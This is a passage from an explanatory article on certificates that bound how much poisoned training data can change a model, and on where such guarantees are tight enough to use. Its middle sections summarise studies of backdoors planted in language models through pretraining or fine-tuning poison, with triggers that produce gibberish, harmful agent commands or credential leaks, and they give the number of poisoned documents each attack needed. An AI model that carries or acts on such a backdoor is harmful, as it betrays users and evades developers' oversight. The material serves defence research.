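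Successful attacks are more informative than failed ones. One attack placed five poisoned images among 500 used for fine-tuning and changed the predicted label of its target image in 88% of trials. For the targets in those successful trials, no sound certificate for the same training run could guarantee the prediction against five altered images if it allowed changes of the same size.

Stronger attacks have raised the known damage to linear classifiers. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five kinds of filter that remove suspicious training points. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, which a defender could have taken as proof that filtering works. Their new attacks did get past and, with 3% of poison added, raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier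 from 12% to 29%. The earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues had raised the error on film reviews to 23% with the same amount of poison, though against a different set of filters.

Any certificate for that film-review classifier at 3% poison must therefore allow an error of at least 29%, and a limit of 35% would be nearly exact. Finding the best possible attack would have taken too much computation, so Koh and colleagues approximated it, and the true worst case may be higher than 29%.

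It is also possible to calculate how much poison an attacker needs to force one particular bad model on the developer. Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu studied thresholds of this kind in 2023. The basic argument is short. Training can come to rest at a model only if the gradients of all the examples cancel out there. Let g be the length of the clean data's average gradient at that model, and G the length of the longest gradient that any permitted poisoned example can have. If the poison amounts to a share q of the clean data, it can cancel the clean gradient only if

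q × G ≥ g

With g = 0.3 and G = 10, the attacker has to add at least 3% poison. No smaller share can make training settle at this model. The proof covers only this model, so it narrows the gap only for attackers who want exactly this one. Another model with nearly the same errors might need less poison, and an ordinary certificate has to rule out all such models.

### The 250-document attack

Large language models are first pretrained to predict text that comes mostly from the web. Researchers used to state the budget for an attack on pretraining as a share of that text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the text.

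The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination with three random seeds. The poison was meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

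Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor worked at every model size they tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and the 250-document attack caused increases of more than 200.

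Further tests showed the same pattern. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning, a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests took about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

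The pretraining experiments cover only simple behaviours that are easy to measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Even so, these results limit what a certificate can prove. In each successful run, 250 added documents made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, so a sound certificate against that behavior can cover at most 249. In the run with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the text. A certificate for 100 documents would cover only about 0.00006%, but it would be within a factor of 2.5 of the best that any sound method could prove. Its small budget would be due almost entirely to the model's fragility rather than a loose bound.

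The ceiling applies only to behaviour after the trigger. The poisoned models wrote normally without it, so this attack does not rule out a certificate that 250 documents cannot change the answers to ordinary prompts. It also does not show that 100 documents are safe, because a better attack might need fewer than 250.

### Harder behaviours and other training stages

Studies from 2026 extend the result to agents, models that carry out actions on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then post-trained them on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when its input contained a trigger. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the results for the largest model depended strongly on the trigger. When the trigger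 was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, the agent issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked after post-training. Results also differed between models given the same number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success within 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results in the main experiments varied widely across seeds. With 0.1% poison and the ordinary trigger, success for the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%. It is too early to say whether a fixed count is enough for behaviours like this.

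In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a clearer threshold. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples, to leak the user's credentials when a trigger appeared. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked for at least 90% of triggered requests. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their seeds had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so an attack that fails once may succeed when the developer retrains.

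Other backdoors need far less poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the rest of the model stays frozen. It reports that a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Experiment | Poison that worked | Poison that did not |
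|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, gibberish | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, harmful command after clean post-training | About 500,000 documents (92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the trigger) | 250 documents |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning, credential leak | About 1,000 examples in most cases | Fewer than 750 examples |
| *Token-Level Generalization*, adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 23 examples | – |

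### Budgets as counts and as fractions

The number of poisoned examples probably matters so much for backdoors because clean text does not contain the trigger. Adding more clean text therefore doesn't show the model how to behave when the trigger appears. Poisoning that lowers the model's general quality is different, because every clean example pushes the model back towards normal behaviour.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this second kind of damage. They corrupted a share q of the pretraining text and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law,

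damage ≈ C × qᵃ

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. A standard argument would give a = 2. If everything changes smoothly, a small share of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to q, and near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss the damage grows with the square of the shift.

Halder and colleagues show that the argument can fail when a few rare examples carry much of the information. In their simplified model, training limits the influence of extreme examples. A strict limit discards useful rare data, while a loose one gives poison more influence. Under the best compromise, damage scales as a fractional power of the amount of poison, with an exponent that also depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one choice of data distribution, the exponent is 1.5 if data are plentiful and 0.67 if they are not. Cutting the poison tenfold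 then cuts the damage by a factor of about 32 in the first case and about 5 in the second, compared with 100 under the smooth argument. These laws describe particular kinds of poison, not the worst case, so they cannot replace a certificate.

A budget stated as a percentage can therefore mislead. Suppose two certificates each claim to rule out the gibberish backdoor when 0.001% of the text is poisoned. The claim is false for the 13-billion-parameter model, because the attack succeeds with 250 documents, which make up less than 0.001% of that model's text. For the 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the text, so the same attack does not refute the claim. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already objected to percentages for image attacks, because success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the dataset.

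Certificates differ in this respect too. Poison enters interval bounds as a share of each batch, while voting certificates cover a number of changes.

Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, but it never did. When they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect. With the dataset size fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate was zero without poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and returned to zero when all of them were.

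Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs clean examples of the task without the trigger to learn that the unusual behaviour goes with the trigger. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the examples don't show which of them the behaviour goes with. Clean data also helped the attack in a small MNIST classifier, where adding 9,000 clean images raised the success rate of 500 poisoned ones from 9.8% to 60.5%.

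For a fixed set of clean data, the true worst-case damage cannot fall as the attacker's budget grows, because an attacker who may alter 5,000 examples can choose to alter only 1,000. Measured damage can fall, as the German experiment shows. A tester who always uses the whole budget, or who tries the poison without the clean data, may see no damage and wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

### Certificates for language models

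Ghitu and Wicker use voting to certify fine-tuning and preference training. In their largest test, they split 50,000 tool-use examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. The certificate proves that poison cannot make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The median radius was 249, out of a maximum of 250. By their definition, this means the proof covers 248 insertions or deletions, or 124 replacements. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, versus 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

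Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

Longer text is harder to certify because a change to one word affects all the words after it. For preference training, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Run-off voting certified that about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same after one change to the data, but only about one token after nine changes. It was easier to prove that the answer would not turn into a particular harmful text. With nine changes, that proof covered eight or nine tokens on average for single prompts, and more than 21 when 100 prompts shared one budget.

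These proofs cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. All the models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in every voting model. Ghitu and Wicker also describe earlier certificates for related problems, including Pei and colleagues' 2023 certificate, which uses voting to protect text classifiers against trigger words.

Extending the vote to pretraining would make the models much worse. To certify 250 insertions, a developer needs at least 500 models and a nearly unanimous vote. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that is 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

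Here the proof is probably very loose, because it assumes that one poisoned document corrupts a whole model, whereas the gibberish attack took more than 100. Suppose that 21 models vote unanimously and that corrupting each one takes 250 documents. The standard count certifies ten insertions, but an attacker would need 11 × 250 = 2,750 to corrupt a majority. A certificate could use the figure of 250 only with a proof that no attack can corrupt a model with fewer documents. No such proof exists yet, and experiments cannot provide one.

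### What attackers know and what they can insert

Many training certificates assume an attacker who knows everything about the training run, including the random seed, which is far more than someone who posts text on the web would know. Sosnin and colleagues even allow for an attacker who watches the parameters during training and changes goals along the way.

But web attackers may be able to insert a lot of poisoned text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on a web page would end up in a training set. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 72% of the comments the researchers inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned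 pages in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

They did not test the attack on live websites, where bot protection could lower the rate, and they used only one set of filters. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the text, as some developers do before training, the gibberish poison disappeared, but about two thirds of the false claims in another attack survived.

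The effect on finished models was also modest. In one test, comments favouring one brand over its rival made up 0.1% of the training text and shifted the preference of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points. Instruction tuning reduced the shift to 2.6 points.

Attackers can poison more data by other routes. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining set. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. By comparison, the 16-model vote on ImageNet described earlier can certify at most eight insertions. The usual certificates therefore allow for too few changes to web data, although they also assume an attacker who knows more than a real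 one would.

For backdoors, the assumption about the attacker's knowledge may not matter much. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack reached 92.7% even though the attacker did not know the architecture, the training settings or the other data, and could not control where the documents landed. A certificate against an attacker who knows this little would have almost the same ceiling. Knowledge matters more when the attacker can alter only a few examples and has to pick the right ones.

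Koh and colleagues argue that defenders should plan for a well-informed attacker anyway. An attacker who wants a particular website to pass as trustworthy knows the relevant test inputs, while the defender may not know which site it is. Secret training details also leak, and developers of open models deliberately publish their data sources and filters. A guarantee that depends on keeping these details secret can fail without anyone noticing.

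The random seed is a better secret than the architecture because a developer can draw it after the data are final and never reveal it. Bagging certificates already rely on this. The guarantee then holds with some probability over the possible seeds, which helps only if most seeds lead to a safe model. In the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues, chance affected the outcome near the threshold of 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples, and an attacker who can insert several times as many has little reason to care about the seed.

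## Where a certificate is tight enough to use

A developer rarely needs to know the exact worst case to make a decision, such as whether to release a model. A loose bound can be enough if it still meets the requirement.

In the invented example from the first section, the best known attack causes 80 errors on 1,000 test images, and a certificate proves that no permitted attack can cause more than 400. If the new model would replace a system that makes 450 errors, the developer can adopt it, because it would make fewer errors even under the worst permitted attack. If the model must stay below 200 errors, the certificate doesn't establish whether it will. If it must stay below 60, it fails, because the known attack causes 80.

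A certificate is tight enough to use if its limit is no higher than the number of errors the developer can accept. If a known attack causes more errors than the developer can accept, the requirement is not met. If the acceptable number is below the certified limit but no known attack exceeds it, the question is unresolved. Tightening the proof from 400 errors to 250 would not help a developer who can accept 450, because the looser limit was already enough, or one who can accept only 200, because 250 is still too high.

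### Fine-tuning a few layers on new data

When fine-tuning, a developer already has a working model and wants to improve it with data from a less trusted source. The developer can always leave the new data out, so a certificate is tight enough if it shows that poison can't make the model worse than it was before. It shows this when the certified accuracy after fine-tuning is higher than the original accuracy.

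Sosnin and colleagues tested this on retinal scans, using a small network that classified them as normal or abnormal. They first trained the network on scans without drusen (deposits under the retina), the rarest kind of abnormality, using a method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Then they froze the convolutional layers, so those weights added no width to the parameter box, and trained only the dense part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen.

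When the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy fell to the original model's accuracy at about 600 wrong labels per batch, or a fifth of the drusen scans. A hospital confident that no batch contains more than 300 wrong labels can therefore fine-tune without risking a drop below the original accuracy on those test images. At 900 wrong labels, the certificate no longer rules out such a drop, though the model might still be fine.

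If the attacker could alter pixels instead, certified accuracy fell below the original accuracy at about 500 scans per batch with changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. The certificate was nearly useless against backdoors, since changing the test scan by 0.009 per pixel pushed certified accuracy below 50% even with clean training data. Most of that problem comes from the finished model or the proof about its test inputs, and Sosnin and colleagues note that a tighter test-time method would improve the result.

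In their other case study, a network predicts steering angles from road images. They trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned its dense layers in batches of 10,000 images from a sixth video, filmed in difficult light. In one setting, the attacker could shift 300 labels per batch by up to 0.01 each. That moves the average label in a batch by at most 0.0003, so the poison's direct effect is tiny. The certified error grew with the number of poisoned labels and depended strongly on how far each label could move. A limit of 0.01 reasonably models a slightly miscalibrated steering sensor, but not an attacker who relabels a left turn as a right turn.

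### Wrong labels on clean inputs

Many developers collect their own images and pay outsiders to label them. An attacker among those outsiders can poison only the labels, so anything the developer computes from the images alone is safe.

This is why Sosnin and colleagues could safely compress the MNIST images before training. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. With each image reduced to 32 numbers, a linear classifier for ten digits has 330 parameters instead of 7,850, and its certificate is also valid for the whole system.

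However, if the developer downloads a feature extractor that someone else trained on web images, an attacker may have poisoned those images, and the label certificate doesn't cover that attack.

### Known kinds of data error

A certificate also becomes more informative when the threat model describes the errors that the data probably contain. Lorenz and colleagues applied such threat models to a survey of 714 adults over 50, who answered 14 questions about their health, sleep and employment. They trained a classifier to predict how often each person visited a doctor, in three categories, and certified its predictions for a test set of 71 people under three assumptions about errors in the training data.

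| Assumed errors in the training data | Predictions certified not to change | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mental-health answers could have been anything | 70 of 71 (98.6%) | 40 of 71 (56.3%) |
| Missing answers to any question could have been anything | 68 of 71 (95.8%) | 38 of 71 (53.5%) |
| Any mental-health answer above the lowest may be one step too optimistic | 65 of 71 (91.5%) | 36 of 71 (50.7%) |

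Suppose the survey team is deciding whether to call back everyone who skipped the mental-health question. According to the certificate, the missing answers could change at most one of the 71 predictions, so for this model the calls aren't worth making. The certificate is useful here even though no attacker is involved, because the team can decide without guessing the missing answers.

In the same table, stability has little to do with accuracy. If the training data contain no errors, the model is right for only 40 of the 71 people. Under the third assumption, 65 predictions are certified not to change, and 29 of those are wrong.

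Lorenz and colleagues conclude that optimistic answers can alter the prediction in the remaining 8.5% of cases. The certificate doesn't establish this, because MIBP-Cert's bounds have some slack and some or all of those six predictions may also be safe. Showing that one of them can change would require finding a permitted set of corrected answers that changes it.

### Deletion requests

European law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and retraining a model after every request is expensive. Some companies could train separate models on separate groups of users, so that each request affects only one model, but that model still has to go offline for partial retraining. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using a stability certificate instead. If the certificate proves that deleting any n records would leave an answer unchanged, the system can keep giving that answer until the number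 of deletion requests reaches n.

Removal is also the case in which interval bounds are tightest. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with changed features, changed labels and arbitrary substitution on a half-moons task with 3,000 examples, and removal left the smallest area without a certificate. Nobody can invent data by deleting it, so every gradient in the calculation comes from an example that is really in the batch. For each parameter,

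upper limit = average of the b − n largest values of u

where b is the batch size and u is again the upper limit on an example's gradient. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, half with a gradient of 0.1 and half with −0.1, and no uncertainty from earlier steps. Deleting five examples can raise the average from 0 to 0.005. Replacing five examples can raise it to 0.055 if the developer clips gradients at 1, which is ten times as much. Removal needs no clipping at all.

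The proof assumes that the remaining examples stay in their original batches, so it doesn't cover retraining with a new shuffle. It also covers only the predicted label, so any confidence score the system displays may change slightly. The stored parameters still reflect the deleted records, so a certificate can postpone retraining but can't replace it. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits neither of the standard definitions of machine unlearning.

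A removal certificate can also apply to poisoning that has already happened. If an attacker has inserted up to n examples into each batch, the clean data are the current data minus those examples. A removal certificate computed on the poisoned dataset therefore proves that the same training run without the inserted examples would have given the same prediction. This guarantee does not hold if the attacker edited or deleted genuine examples.

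### Budgets that match where the data came from

Most certificates are stated in terms of the number of poisoned examples, but developers seldom know how many examples an attacker can alter. They may know more about who supplied the data and when.

A certificate for a voting ensemble can bound the effect of corrupt suppliers instead of corrupt examples. Suppose 11 hospitals contribute scans and the developer trains one base model on each hospital's data. If the models vote 9 to 2, corrupting any three hospitals cannot change the prediction, because the worst result is then 6 to 5. This holds whether a corrupt hospital alters one scan or all of them. The drawback is that each model learns from a single hospital.

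This works only if new identities are hard to create. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker may pose as many users and that someone who posts text online can always post more. Wang and Feizi instead limit the attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is how long it lasted. Within that period, the attacker may insert and delete any number of examples. The main assumption is that attackers can't backdate anything. They can delay a genuine item by blocking it and uploading it again later, but the removal and the new upload then both fall within the attack period.

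One defence trains a new model each month on that month's data and lets the latest 24 models vote. If an attack began at most eight months ago, it can have affected only the eight newest models. If the 16 older models vote 14 to 2 for a label, that label still wins 14 to 10 when all eight newer models vote against it, so the attack can't change the prediction.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. For a sizable share of the test headlines, the vote provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or attacks at any time that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The duration limits are lower because they cover more attacks. A duration limit of eight months, for example, covers every attack that began in the last eight months, plus earlier attacks that lasted no longer than that. Even a unanimous vote of 24 models can't certify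 more than 12 months by either measure, so these certificates are fairly close to the maximum. The dataset averages 2,703 headlines a month, so eight months include more than 21,000 headlines, far more than a certificate that counts examples could allow.

Splitting the data by month reduced accuracy only slightly, because news changes quickly. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For world news, the older data reduced accuracy from 59.0% to 25.6%. Monthly models would lose more accuracy on a subject that changes slowly. The certificate also fails against an attacker who began two years ago and never stopped, because that attacker may have poisoned all 24 models.

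#### Attackers who watch the model learn

When a system trains continually, attackers can adjust their poison to what the model has learned so far. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies simple models against such attacks. Each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who sees the current parameters before choosing it. This probability might represent the share of malicious users.

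Their proof bounds the average damage over an unlimited run. It uses a function λ that assigns a number to every parameter setting. In the long run, λ can't keep rising, so its average change per step is zero, and adding this change to the damage leaves the average the same. Therefore

average damage ≤ the largest possible value of (damage at θ + expected change in λ at the next step)

where the maximum covers all parameter settings θ and all data points the attacker may submit. Any λ gives a valid bound. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for the one that gives the lowest.

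For example, suppose a website estimates an average rating, and each new rating moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards it. Honest ratings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Five per cent of ratings come from attackers, who can submit anything from −10 to 10. With the best quadratic λ, we can prove that the long-run average of the squared error is at most 0.71. Attackers who submit 10 every time raise this average to 0.55, so the bound is at most 30% too high. The bound doesn't grow with the number of ratings, because the proof uses the fact that new ratings gradually erase the effect of old ones.

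The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the estimate may be much further off at a particular moment. Bose and colleagues have worked out the method for mean estimation and linear classifiers, but not for deep networks.

### Uses that need no tight number

A developer can act on the certified predictions and handle the others differently. MIBP-Cert returns a label only if it has the highest score for every parameter setting in the final box, and otherwise abstains. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, certifies the answers for 7,000 and sends the other 3,000 to its staff. If poisoning could have changed only 500 answers, the loose bound leads to 2,500 unnecessary reviews, but staff still check every answer that poisoning could have changed. A developer who has fine-tuned a model could instead use the original model's answer whenever the new model's answer isn't certified.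 An attacker may still be able to reduce the number of certified answers and overwhelm the staff with reviews.

Certificates can also show which data don't need checking. The developer treats one source at a time as untrusted and computes a bound for each. If the bound meets the requirement with supplier A untrusted, nobody has to inspect A's data, however loose the proof is. If the bound doesn't meet it with supplier B untrusted, B's data are worth inspecting, although they may be harmless. In the survey example, it is likewise more promising to check for optimistic answers than for missing ones. These results don't cover several untrusted sources at once, because two suppliers who are each harmless alone might do damage together.

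In private prediction, where a more stable answer needs less random noise, every additional certified record helps. If no replacement of n records can change the answer of a two-class model, Sosnin and colleagues can set the scale of the noise to

(6/ε) × e^(−εn/6)

where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 2 and a certificate for 10 records, the noise reverses the answer 6.7% of the time. With 15 records, this falls to 1.3%. The standard method, which assumes that one record can always change the answer, reverses it 18% of the time. A proof that certifies only 10 records when the truth is 30 is very loose, but it still removes most of these errors.

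On three tasks, including film reviews and retinal scans, this method kept models almost as accurate as they were without noise, with ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. It doesn't help with predictions near the decision boundary, because those have no certificate.

### Ranking training set-ups

If a loose bound can't give the true damage, it might at least show which of two training set-ups is safer. Steinhardt and colleagues recommended their bounds for comparing defences. But this works only if the slack is similar in both cases. Take two invented set-ups:

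| | True worst case (errors) | Slack in the proof | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up A | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Set-up B | 200 | 50 | 250 |

B has the better certificate, although an attacker could do twice as much damage to B as to A. A developer who needs a guarantee of at most 300 errors should still choose B, since nobody can prove that A meets the requirement. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the certificate that B's design makes models more robust.

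Interval bounds get looser as models get larger and train for longer, so ranking models by these bounds will tend to favour small, briefly trained ones, whether or not they are safer.

To prove that one set-up is more robust than another, we have to show that its certified limit is lower than the damage a real attack does to the other. In the rating example, suppose the website moves its estimate a hundredth of the way instead of a tenth. The certified limit falls from 0.71 to 0.30. This is below the error of 0.55 that submitting 10 every time causes with the larger step, so the smaller step is certainly safer. It also makes the estimate slower to follow a real change in opinion.

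Bose and colleagues used certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) for linear image classifiers. They tried 25 combinations and looked for a low sum of the ordinary loss and a weighted certificate. They computed this sum on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then tested the chosen settings on a different pair, 1 and 7, to avoid tuning on the test task. With 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the losses under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limits.

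They also trained a simple reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers for helpfulness. Settings with poor certificates were also vulnerable to actual attacks. This supports using certificates to discard bad settings, but it is weaker evidence for using them to rank the good ones.

One reported result is hard to explain by the certificate. Adding specially shaped noise during training greatly reduced the error under attack when estimating averages. But in the certificate's formula, more noise always raises the bound, so minimising the bound should lead to no noise.

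### Reading a certificate

A figure such as "600 wrong labels" means little without its conditions. The table lists the conditions for the retinal-scan certificate and, for comparison, for the vote on news headlines.

| | Retinal scans (Sosnin and colleagues) | News headlines (Wang and Feizi) |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker change? | Labels of the new scans | Anything published during the attack |
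| How much? | 600 labels in each batch of 6,000 | Any amount, for a limited number of months |
| What must stay fixed? | Random seed, order of the examples, training settings | Random seed, training settings, publication dates |
| Can chance make the proof wrong? | No | No |
| What did the developer give up? | Large batches, two passes through the data, most layers frozen | Each model sees one month of data, and 24 models vote |
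| What does it leave out? | Poison in the earlier training data, altered pixels, triggers | Poison in the language model that supplies the features, longer attacks |

The budget for the scans applies to each batch, but a hospital is more likely to know the error rate of its whole archive. If 18% of the dataset's 7,754 drusen scans, about 1,400, have wrong labels and the developer shuffles the scans at random, a batch with 3,000 drusen scans contains 540 wrong labels on average. The chance that it contains more than 600 is well below 0.1%. As in the earlier example of random shuffling, the certificate then covers many more wrong labels, about 1,400 in total, but only with high probability.

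The certificate covers a single training run, so a retrained model needs a new one. For certificates based on random sampling, the reader also needs to know the permitted probability of error and whether it applies to each prediction or to the whole test set.

Like the voting radius, a certificate against changed labels holds even if the developer computed it from data that already contain the poison, because changing the same labels back stays within the budget. A certificate against removed examples does not, because removing more examples cannot restore the missing ones. The bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues also require clean data.

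Finally, the developer should check how much accuracy the certificate gives up compared with the best model they could have trained without one. A certified accuracy of 70% may look good beside the same model's 72% on clean data, but less so if ordinary training would have reached 90%. For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues report that a higher clipping threshold κ raised certified accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean data. Their rule for replaced examples implies the opposite, since a higher threshold gives each poisoned example more influence, so they may mean stricter clipping. Either way, the developer has to choose between certified accuracy and accuracy on clean data.

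Official guidance leaves this choice to the organisation that uses the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a common vocabulary of attacks and mitigations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a presentation, Vassilev told organisations that they can't maximise both accuracy and robustness to attacks and have to set priorities for each use. A hospital that screens scans and a website that sorts headlines could therefore reasonably accept different losses of accuracy for the same guarantee.
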